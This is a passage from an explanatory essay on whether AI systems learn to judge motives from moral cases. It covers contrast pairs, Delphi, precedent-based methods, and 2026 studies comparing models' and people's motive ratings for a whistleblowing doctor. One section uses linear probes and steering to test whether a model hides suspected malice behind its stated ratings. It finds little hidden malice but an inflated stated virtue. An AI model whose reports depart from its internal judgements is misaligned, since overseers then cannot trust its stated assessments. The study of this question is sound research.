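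The model closely matches people's average answers, but it has several adjustable numbers, and matching an average doesn't show that any one person reasons this way. The researchers also supplied the options and their effects, which a learner reading an ordinary record would have to work out.

The same test can help identify motive. If reporting her colleague would have stopped the fraud without hurting him, the dutiful doctor would still have done it, but the spiteful one wouldn't. A single report isn't enough to tell which she is, because both doctors file the same one. It would be more useful to know what she did when a friend's bills looked equally odd.

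### What contrast pairs can and can't do

A *contrast pair* is two cases that differ in only one feature. For example, two doctors send the same report about the same guilty colleague, one from duty and the other from spite. If the two cases have different labels and both labels are correct, no rule that uses only the cases' shared features can explain the labels.

A single pair of cases that differ only in motive doesn't identify the rule. When the outcome is good, changing the motive changes the verdict under both the motive rule and the "both" rule, so the learner can't tell those two apart. When the outcome is bad, the same is true of the motive rule and the "either" rule. The learner therefore needs one pair of each kind, which together make up the four columns of the table.

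With 5% label error, the case of a spiteful doctor who reports a guilty colleague favours motive over outcome by 19 to 1. Pairing it with the case of a dutiful doctor who also reports a guilty colleague leaves those odds unchanged, because judging by motive and judging by outcome give the dutiful doctor the same verdict. Her case is included to rule out other differences that a learner could use instead of motive. In an ordinary collection, for example, the spiteful doctors' reports might also be longer or ruder. A learner that judges only by outcome also does worse on pairs. It gives both doctors the same verdict, so it scores 50% on pairs where motive changes the label, compared with 95% on the original 1,000 cases.

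Writing many good pairs is difficult. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4 fill in templates for 50 scenarios, each with eight versions. In one scenario, an architect's renovation temporarily deprives residents of a park. The versions vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the architect does the work or fails to stop a colleague. GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart, so people had to supervise that step. In a test of ten scenarios, participants found harm less permissible when it was used as a means, but whether the harm was avoidable mattered more to them. These versions vary intention and circumstances, so pairs that vary motive would need their own templates.

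A trainer who lacks such pairs can state the rule instead. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 200 arithmetic problems whose answer was always two more than the first number and two less than the second. On new problems where these rules disagreed, the model followed the first rule about 65% of the time and the second about 35%. Putting a hint about which number to use before each training example raised the figure for the second rule to about 52% but lowered the figure for the first to 54%. When the researchers also trained the model not to give the right answer after a misleading hint, it followed the intended rule at least 96% of the time. The same method could presumably teach a model to judge by motive, but only if the trainer already knew that motive was the right basis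 for the verdict.

Contrast pairs also make motive easier to see than it is in life, because at least one version usually has to state it or hint at it. Collections of single cases often do the same. *BASIL* (2025) reproduces an item from Moral Stories, a collection of short moral cases, in which Donald sees a computer game at a friend's house. A separate line says that he intends to take the game home and play it. A learner trained on such cases may learn to use a stated aim or motive without learning to find an unstated one.

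Mixed motives are even harder to fit into pairs. Three doctors might all care about stopping fraud and all loathe the colleague they report. For the first, either motive would have been enough. The second needed both. The third would have reported him without loathing him, though the loathing made it more enjoyable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' test can tell the doctors apart by removing the end of the fraud, the harm to the colleague, or both, and asking whether each doctor would still have made the report. A label that allows only "good motive" or "bad motive" would hide these differences. Annotators who had to choose one would probably disagree, and a learner that assumed 5% random error would treat their disagreement as careless mistakes.

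## What have systems learned from collections of moral cases?

Since the 1990s, researchers have built systems that work from recorded moral cases. The collections have grown from a few dozen cases to more than a million, and the later systems read ordinary sentences instead of facts entered by hand. Several collections record motives, intentions or purposes, which makes it possible to see what the systems did with them, although nobody designed the collections to isolate motive.

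### Jack, Jill and 59 cases

Guarini's Moral Case Classifier, a neural network with only 57 units, is the smallest of the trained systems and the easiest to inspect. It reads a case one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The rest of the case comes from six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as the suffering of many innocent people. After each phrase, the network stores a copy of its internal state and combines it with the next phrase. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

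Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. At first he gave it a target only at the end of each case, and some versions never learned the task. When he also gave it a target for the case so far after each phrase, those versions could learn the task, and the others learned it faster. This is a little like the casuist's method of changing one circumstance at a time.

Guarini's network learned to group similar cases without being given information about which were alike. Each of the 24 hidden units between its input and output assigns a number to every case, so each case is a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction of greatest variation, permissible cases lay at one end and impermissible ones at the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief from extreme suffering and freedom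 from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end.

The burden cases come from an example of Thomson's, in which you wake up to find that strangers have connected your kidneys to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The training set had four cases of each kind, and the network gave the expected answer in all 33 new cases of each kind.

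Inside the network, though, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how spread out a group is. In one dimension, it is the distance from the group's centre divided by the group's standard deviation. If a point is 4 units from the centre of a group with a standard deviation of 4, its distance from that group is 1. If the same point is 3 units from the centre of a second group with a standard deviation of 1, its distance from that group is 3, so it counts as closer to the first group.

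To explain the mismatch, Guarini tested the parts of the case separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a blank and kept the freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. He concluded that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, even when they occur together. He also concluded that killing outweighs freedom only at the network's last step. Such principles are *contributory*, meaning that they specify whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much, and other features can outweigh it.

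Dancy, a particularist, suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* questions that suggestion, and Guarini's analysis of the similarity space gives further reasons for doubt. If "killing to escape a burden" counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why the case lay near the permissible ones. If killing did not usually count either for or against an act, a learner could not apply old cases to new ones and would have to store every verdict separately.

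Dancy does allow that a feature can count for or against an act by default, and that circumstances can reverse or cancel this. Guarini replies with the example of people trapped in a cave by a man stuck in the entrance. Even if it is permissible to kill him when that is the only way out, the case still seems more like one in which they have to wound him badly than one in which they only have to ask him to move. That resemblance makes sense only if the killing still counts against the act.

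Guarini thinks the truth may lie between the two camps, and that morality may consist not of exceptionless rules but of real general tendencies with too many qualifications for anyone to list. The network is only modest evidence for this, because its training labels already treated killing and burdens in a regular way and its input features were all ready-made. Guarini points out that rape and enslavement both violate a person's autonomy, but a network given only the words "rapes" and "enslaves" would not detect what they have in common. Similarly, the network could learn that revenge counts against an act only because the input named the motive as revenge.

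### Programs that compare cases

In the 1990s, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller, a program that compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. A person first entered each case as a set of linked facts, including who was involved, how they were related, what they could do, and the reasons for and against doing it. Truth-Teller then matched the reasons in the two cases and produced a short text describing which reasons they shared and which applied to only one, but it didn't decide what anyone should do.

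McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, used cases that the ethics board of an American engineering society had decided under the society's professional code. A user entered a new case as a timeline of events in a restricted vocabulary. SIROCCO searched for past cases with similar kinds of facts, then checked whether those facts were related in similar ways and occurred in a similar order. It returned past cases and sections of the code likely to matter, and left the verdict to the user. McLaren thought that a phrase like "hold paramount the safety of the public" is too abstract to apply directly, and gets much of its practical meaning from the cases in which the board has applied it.

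In 2014, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson presented GenEth, a system that infers a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. Each case is a choice between two actions, and the user scores how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm or respecting autonomy. GenEth subtracts one action's scores from the other's and searches for conditions on the differences that separate the cases in which the first action is better from those in which it is worse.

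Suppose a care robot can either tell a doctor that a patient has refused her medicine or accept the refusal. In this invented example, telling the doctor scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −1 and +1. Telling the doctor is therefore two points better at preventing harm and two points worse for autonomy, and ethicists agree that the robot should do it. If the patient has only refused a vitamin pill, telling the doctor might be no better at preventing harm and still two points worse for autonomy, and they agree that the robot should not do it. The rule "tell the doctor if that is at least one point better at preventing harm" fits both cases, but so does a rule that requires two points. Choosing between the rules would require another case.

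Unlike a neural network, GenEth returns a principle that people can read and dispute. But in all three programs, people identified what mattered before the comparison began. The scores in the robot example also leave out motive, which is reasonable for a system that has to choose an action rather than judge what somebody else has done. As Thomson said of the pilot, someone deciding what to do needs to look at the options and not at their own intentions.

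### Delphi and the bear

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described Delphi, a language model fine-tuned to answer short moral questions in plain English without the need for hand-coding. They put it online, where the public sent it more than four million queries. Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. These come mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, whom researchers paid to do small tasks online.

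The 1.7 million judgements are not all separate human verdicts. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), explains how the researchers enlarged the collection. They took rules that people had written, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", and automatically generated opposites for Delphi to reject. They also turned statements into questions and attached different amounts of background to the same action.

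Crowdworkers judged 92.8% of Delphi's answers plausible in a test on 1,000 items it had not seen. Three crowdworkers rated each answer, and the majority decided. In a separate test of how much training it needed, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% with all of them. Most of its skill at this task therefore seems to have come from the model it was built on, which had already learned from a great deal of text and from questions about common sense.

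The kind of example mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues trained one version on simple items like "speaking" and another on a mixture that included more complex ones like "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture reached 89.7% agreement, compared with 87.1% for the other, even though its training set was one-seventh the size. This fits the argument that a learner needs cases in which a detail changes the verdict.

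Jiang and colleagues' best-known example varies the purpose of an act. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child as wrong, so it didn't approve of everything done for that purpose. In a test with 259 invented situations, adding a detail always moved Delphi's answer in the same direction as people's answers, and in 74.5% of cases by a matching amount.

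The bear examples show that the stated purpose affected Delphi's verdicts, but they don't separate purpose from outcome. "To save a child" also implies that a child was in danger and suggests that the child survived. A learner that judged only by results would give the same three answers. A better test would describe a hunter who shoots a bear for its skin and unknowingly saves a child the bear was about to attack.

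### What Delphi got wrong

Delphi often made mistakes that few people would make. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query it could get wrong. Its knowledge of other cultures was also uneven. It correctly treated kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

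To measure social bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the sentences and about 6% of those on groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have described how the world is, not how it ought to be. A "yes" or "no" label doesn't show which was meant, and the label "wrong" similarly doesn't show whether an act or a person is bad.

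The researchers tried two remedies. One was to collect new human answers to 78,131 of the public's queries, many of them about race or gender, and train on those too. This reduced the rejections from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other was a hybrid system that combined Delphi's answers with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It splits a sentence into parts, rewords it, gets an answer for each version, and finds a large set of answers that don't contradict each other. The verdict is the majority answer in that set. In one example, the hybrid system gives a neutral verdict on "shooting a bear to save your child". Delphi alone gives a negative one, although it is neutral on "defending your child by shooting a bear". So even when a purpose affected Delphi's verdict, the effect could depend on the wording.

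The hybrid system was 3.7 points more accurate on difficult queries from the public and 2 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank items. Jiang and colleagues present it as a step towards reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other. In their system, though, the rules can overrule judgements but are never revised in response to them.

In 2022, Fraser and colleagues tested whether Delphi had learned a consistent moral outlook by giving it standard questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral principles. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the principles associated with the groups who had supplied the labels. One would expect this of a successful learner, and it helps clarify what the 92.8% measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the narrow sample drew criticism, particularly because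 Delphi's creators had presented the system as a future source of moral judgement rather than just a summary of the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues now say that Delphi only predicts what its participants would say and is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

### Stories that record an intention

About 144,000 of the Norm Bank's items come from Moral Stories, the source of the item about Donald and the computer game. Emelin and colleagues published its 12,000 short narratives in 2021. Each one gives a social norm, a situation and a person's intention, then splits into two branches. The person pursues the intention in both, respecting the norm in one and breaking it in the other, and each branch ends with a consequence. Donald might ask to borrow the game in one branch and slip it into his bag in the other.

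Models were better at classifying an action as moral or immoral when they also saw the norm, the situation and the intention than when they saw the action alone. Writing the stories was harder than classifying the actions. An action had to achieve the intention and also respect or break the norm as instructed, and the models often managed only part of this. Emelin and colleagues improved the results by having several specialised models generate and select the text together.

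The two branches of each story share the same intention and differ only in the action, so the intention can't explain why one action is moral and the other isn't. A learner trained on these stories can learn that some ways of getting what you want are wrong, but not that the same act can be better or worse depending on what the person wants. Delphi's training provided even less information about intention, since it used the stories' intentions with only some of the actions.

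### Precedents for language models

Newer language models can read a case and compare it with others without further training, which has revived SIROCCO's approach. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build a stock of precedents. They started with 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, and held workshops with 20 legal experts to find out which facts would change the right response. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, one such fact was whether children played the games. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question, changing one fact at a time, and members of the public were to correct these versions and rate possible responses.

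The same method could produce contrast pairs for motive, if the experts thought motive mattered. For the doctor who reports her colleague, they might list how carefully she checked the bills, what she stood to gain and whether she hated him. Feng and colleagues describe how to build the repository but don't test whether it improves a model's answers.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a three-step method for deciding new cases from precedents. First, a program turns each past case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one. A person or a language model then decides which of these are similar enough to count as precedents. Finally, the decisions in those precedents determine the new decision.

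Chen and Zhang compared giving people or language models precedents with giving them written guidelines. In one task, the people and models predicted whether moderators of three Reddit forums had kept or removed a comment. In the other, they predicted how toxic two groups of people had found a post. Precedents worked better than guidelines for four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people made the predictions and 21 to 33 when language models did. For the fifth group, the moderators of a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

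In four of the five groups, precedents helped only when they were binding. People who read the same past cases but made the final decision themselves did no better than people with guidelines. In the fifth group, binding precedents did not help, but people who were free to decide for themselves did 20 points better than people with guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that this forum's moderators were more tolerant of unclear cases.

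Binding precedents are therefore a good way to reproduce a community's past decisions, which is what "accurate" means in this experiment. Neither task required a moral verdict, and the method would have difficulty with motive. The doctor who reports a colleague out of duty and the one who does so out of spite file the same report, so their cases would have very similar embeddings and a search would probably retrieve them together. The judgement would then depend on whether the person or model choosing the precedents noticed the difference in motive and treated it as important.

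Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, defends precedents on more general grounds. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with a written list of principles, which another model used to judge Claude's answers. Caputo argues that a word like "fairness" in such a list means whatever the model learned from its training text, while a set of decided cases gives it a more definite meaning. People can also agree about cases when they disagree about theory, as Jonsen and Toulmin found on their commission. When Caputo wrote most of the essay, in 2024, nobody had yet used precedents in this way to train a language model.

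The essay also gives a good reason not to rely on cases alone. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the example whether he must also use his left hand or put his hat under the seat. Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, thought that judges face a similar problem when several principles fit the past decisions equally well, and said they should choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. A learner that can't tell from its cases whether motive or outcome decides the verdict would also need a standard like this for choosing between them, which the cases can't provide.

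### General models on Delphi's questions

Jiang and colleagues used Delphi's lead over general language models to argue that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. These are the main results on Norm Bank items:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
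| Delphi | 92.8% |

A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 20 points, above GPT-4's score without examples. GPT-3 is very unlikely to have had better moral judgement than its successor, so the examples probably showed it what kind of answer the labels contained and where the crowdworkers separated acceptable from bad. Delphi trained on items from the same collection, which probably explains some of its lead.

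*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that models need so much teaching. Four openly available models, trained only to predict text, each labelled 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank without seeing any human labels. The method starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them to find a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. All four models reached at least 81% agreement with the human labels. For three of them, fine-tuning on their own labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones.

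These models still did worse than Delphi on the human rights sentences, failing 4.1% of the time even with the new method, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. Versions of the same models trained as chatbots failed 9.85% of the time. The Norm Bank scores are less directly comparable, because Alizadeh and colleagues used only a small sample of one type of item and checked the answers against the original labels, whereas people rated Delphi's answers. Their largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024, so the results don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would score.

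Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can judge motives. One of the sampled items is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. A model can reject that claim without considering why anyone quit or what happened next, so its answer would not help predict how it would judge the spiteful doctor.

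## Do today's language models read motives as people do?

Two studies from late 2026 directly tested how language models read motives, using a story much like the one about the doctor who reports her colleague. Wu and Dreher compared the motives that people and models attribute to such a doctor. Wu and Shi then examined one model's internals to find out where the differences come from.

### Dr Bauer and the false bills

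Both studies use a scenario that Brotzeller and colleagues wrote to study how people judge whistleblowers. Readers imagine working at a hospital where a physician, Dr Schmitt, has billed an insurer for more services than the patients received. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Bauer tells nobody or informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper, and the text gives no reason for his choice.

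Readers then rate twelve statements about what Bauer wanted, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). The statements cover four motives, with three statements for each: duty ("do the right thing"), concern for others ("help others"), self-interest ("gain an advantage") and hostility ("harm others"). Readers also rate Bauer on 16 character traits, such as honesty, kindness and loyalty.

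Brotzeller and colleagues had collected ratings from two groups. The first was 125 people, with an average age of 34, recruited through a university mailing list and the website of a popular psychology magazine. The scenario they read described the fraud as a recent event in their own team. The second was 742 members of an online panel, with an average age of 49. In their version, they had heard about the fraud some time after it happened.

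On average, people did not think Bauer was hostile if he kept the matter inside the hospital. On a scale where 2 means "disagree", the smaller group's average hostility rating was 2.06 when he stayed silent, 1.98 when he told the compliance department, 2.50 when he told the authorities and 3.68 when he went to the newspaper. People seem to have taken the most damaging way of reporting as a clue to his motive.

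### Similar verdicts, kinder motives

Wu and Dreher gave the scenario to five models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each version 200 times, always in the role of a person whose age, gender and student status matched the human group. The table shows how the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, with the three ways of reporting combined. The human figures come from the smaller group.

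| Rating | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +1.12 | +0.62 | +2.21 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +1.74 | +0.62 | +4.95 | +3.93 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +1.74 | +0.65 | +2.15 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −1.06 | −0.31 | −2.76 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.26 | +0.49 | −0.38 |

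People and all the models rated Bauer's character more highly when he reported the fraud, and rated him as more motivated by duty. Every model also rated him as more concerned for others, but people's average rating for this hardly changed. People were more inclined to think him hostile, while the models' hostility ratings showed no consistent change.

One reason for the difference may be that people can see a kind motive for staying silent. The "others" in "wanted to help others" could include a colleague, whom a doctor might be protecting by keeping quiet. If people thought of that and the models mostly didn't, the models' ratings for concern would rise more than people's when Bauer spoke up, even if the models were no more generous to whistleblowers. But the models also gave higher ratings for concern when Bauer told the compliance department, with averages from 4.86 to 5.33, compared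 with 3.38 for people.

Hostility was also less strongly linked to the models' ratings of Bauer's character than to people's. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after allowing for the other motives and for what he did. For most of the models, the rating was between 0.07 points lower and 0.01 points higher. The difference from people was statistically reliable for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is hard to know how much weight to give this difference, because the link is weak even among people, and the models gave so many ratings near the ends of the scale that there was less variation in which a link could appear.

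Each model's ratings also varied far less than people's seem to. The larger human group gave Bauer 0.34 points less credit for duty than the smaller one, but no model's ratings differed by more than 0.07 points between the two versions. We can't tell what caused the human difference, because the groups differed in age, recruitment and the version they read. Still, 200 answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from 200 people.

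Newer models are also more generous than people. In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the scenario to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, all made by Anthropic. When Bauer reported the fraud, the models rated his concern 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower and his hostility 0.08 to 1.71 points lower, depending on the model and on whom he told. Their ratings for duty were roughly the same as people's, except that they were higher when he went to the newspaper. Anthropic's AI for Science programme supported Wu's work, but the company had no role in the study.

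### How a probe reads a motive

A model may rate hostility low because it doesn't suspect malice, or it may suspect malice but not report it because its training discouraged accusing people who expose fraud. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

As a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, but researchers can test what information they carry. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

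reading = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The *h*s are numbers taken from the model, while a computer chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the reading is high for texts with a certain feature and low for texts without it.

Wu and Shi made one probe for each motive, using 70 everyday events, each written in four versions. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs has a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, Tom believes that people should respect rules, worries about the dog because it is alone all day, hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. The rest of the text stays the same, which extends the idea of a contrast pair to four motives and prevents a probe from relying on what Tom did.

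The researchers then gave the Bauer scenario to Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose internal state outsiders can inspect. Just before the model answered, they recorded the probe's reading and the model's stated rating, which is the average of the six possible answers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model gives a 70% probability to "1" and 30% to "2", its stated rating is 1.3.

To compare the two readings, Wu and Shi put them on a common scale, where 1 is the average for the everyday texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for those that state its opposite. They treated duty as the opposite of hostility, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. For example, if texts stating hostility get an average hostility rating of 4 and texts stating duty get an average of 1, a hostility rating of 1.3 for Bauer becomes (1.3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.1.

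### Little malice to conceal

If Gemma were concealing a suspicion of malice, the internal reading for hostility should be well above the stated one. These are the results for the versions in which Bauer tells the compliance department or the authorities:

| Motive | Compliance: internal | Compliance: stated | Authorities: internal | Authorities: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
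| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The internal and stated readings for hostility and self-interest were too close to tell apart statistically. The internal reading for hostility was slightly higher both times, so slight concealment is possible, though there was little hostility to conceal. The probe did detect hostility when the scenario said outright that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, with the internal reading rising to between 0.90 and 1.01.

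For duty and concern, the stated rating was far above the internal reading. Gemma gave Bauer a higher rating for duty than it gave people in the everyday texts that state duty outright. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Bauer believed reporting was his professional duty, the internal reading rose to the level of those texts. The stated rating had less room to rise because it was already high.

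The researchers conclude that the malice missing from Gemma's ratings is also missing from its internal representations, while the extra virtue is added only when Gemma reports a rating. The conclusion about malice is better supported. A linear probe detects only what a weighted sum of the model's activations can pick out, and another of their tests suggests that it misses things. When they added that Bauer and Schmitt were rivals for a position, the stated rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 on the common scale, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. Gemma must have used the rivalry in some form that the probe didn't detect. Some of the apparently added duty and concern could be inside the model in a similar form. The conclusion about malice is less open to this doubt, because a sentence giving Bauer a grudge raised the internal reading for hostility by 0.24 and the stated rating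 by 0.20.

Wu and Shi also tested whether changing Gemma's internal state would change its ratings. They took the average state for texts stating hostility, subtracted the average state for texts stating duty, and added a fraction of the difference to Gemma's state just before it answered. When they added 88% of the difference, Gemma's average hostility rating matched people's. The model therefore responds to something close to what the probe measures.

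However, the change also affected the ratings for motives other than hostility. It brought self-interest close to the human level and raised concern, which was already too high. The rating for duty was harder to correct. Pushing the state away from duty had little effect until the push reached about 80% of the full difference, and then the rating fell steeply to well below the human level. No single adjustment made all four of Gemma's ratings match people's.

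### A grudge in one sentence

On a rating scale, readers may be rating motives they might never have thought of themselves. Brotzeller and colleagues had therefore also asked 201 people to explain in their own words why Stephan, an insurance company employee, acted as he did after learning that colleagues had given customers misleading advice. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted the human and model answers by motive, without labels showing which were which.

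The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned a hostile motive, such as revenge. In some of Gemma's versions, the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues. In others, they added an irrelevant sentence about him moving an armchair.

| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, with armchair | Gemma, with grudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
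| Told the compliance department | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Gemma could attribute hostility, but hardly ever did so until the text supplied a reason. It may then have attributed hostility too readily. A man with a grudge can still report his colleagues because they misled customers, just as the doctor who loathes her colleague might report him mainly to stop the fraud. But nobody showed the grudge version to people, who might have reacted just as strongly, because readers of a short story expect every detail to matter.

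The figures for the other motives are less stable. When Stephan told the compliance department, Gemma mentioned duty in 35% of its answers, compared with about 72% of people's, although its generous duty ratings would suggest the opposite. Adding the sentence about the armchair raised Gemma's figure to 72%. The armchair is irrelevant to why Stephan reported the misconduct, so these percentages are weak evidence about how Gemma interprets duty.

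The free answers do support the idea that people find kind motives for silence. When Stephan told nobody, 53% of people mentioned concern for others, compared with 13% of Gemma's answers. All of Gemma's answers mentioned self-interest. So Gemma's answers were generous only when the man reported, and were less generous than people's when he told nobody.

### Intentions and side effects

Other experiments vary what an agent intends, which is easier to control than motive. Fränken and colleagues, whose scenarios include the architect renovating a park, asked 100 people and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, whether the agent intended the harm. People and both models rated the harm as more intentional when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. But the models often avoided the question by choosing a neutral answer, or gave the lowest possible rating. Both models are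 now long out of date, but their answers show that models' reluctance to attribute bad intentions is not new.

Later work gives a more complicated picture. In a well-known experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a plan purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. His attitude is the same in both. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

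*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested models on 80 scenarios with good or bad side effects. Models trained only to predict text rated the two kinds of side effect as similarly intentional. Fine-tuning increased the difference in every model tested, so that they rated bad effects as more intentional than good ones. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply makes models charitable.

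Perhaps a model's judgement of someone's motive depends on its judgement of the act. Reporting fraud is good, so the model attributes good motives to Bauer. Staying silent and harming the environment are bad, so the Bauer who stays silent gets less credit and the chairman gets more blame. People do this too, as Alicke found with the speeding driver who wanted to hide cocaine. A reader who judged this way would have particular trouble with the spiteful doctor, whose motive is worse than her act.

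None of these studies tested that explanation, and one result counts against it by showing that a disapproving verdict does not always lead a model to blame someone. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people largely agreed about whether patients were responsible for harmful behaviour. But in a separate set of stories, the models were much less willing than people to say that a patient was at fault for missing out on a kidney.

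### One mechanism for theft and bad manners

If verdicts do influence how models read motives, it would help to know what produces the verdicts. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgement or judge a theft the same way they judge a rude remark. They studied 14 fairly small open models using 227 pairs of short phrases. A moral pair might contrast comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs concerned prudence, manners, taste, evidence, or things that are good or bad in a general sense, such as a good or bad harvest.

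The researchers studied *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier words to the word the model is currently processing. They ran a model on the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from the better phrase, then measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they had already picked out ten heads that strongly affected moral answers. If these heads were specific to morality, they should have accounted for more of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The heads accounted for about the same share in both cases, with a ratio of 1.00 when the phrase ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

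The heads also affected how models scored ordinary moral sentences. On 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test cases, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between a model's scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

The models usually distinguished morality from manners. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they favoured the human annotators' choice of standard 81 to 92% of the time. Removing the information about the moral standard from the internal state weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. Judging therefore seems to depend mostly on general processing, and slightly on recognising that the question is moral.

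A general mechanism for judging good and bad might explain why Wu and Shi could not raise hostility without raising self-interest, but it doesn't explain why concern for others also rose. A simple scale from good to bad would have lowered it. Liga and colleagues also tested only whether models classify a phrase as good or bad, not whether they can identify someone's motive. A model could use the same attention heads for every verdict and still infer motives elsewhere in the network.

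### Too charitable, or are people too suspicious?

Dr Bauer has no true motive because nobody wrote one for him, so when a model rates him as less hostile than people do, the difference doesn't show which of them is wrong.

Evidence about real whistleblowers gives the models some support. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards did. But surveys are a poor way to detect spite, since few people would admit to it.

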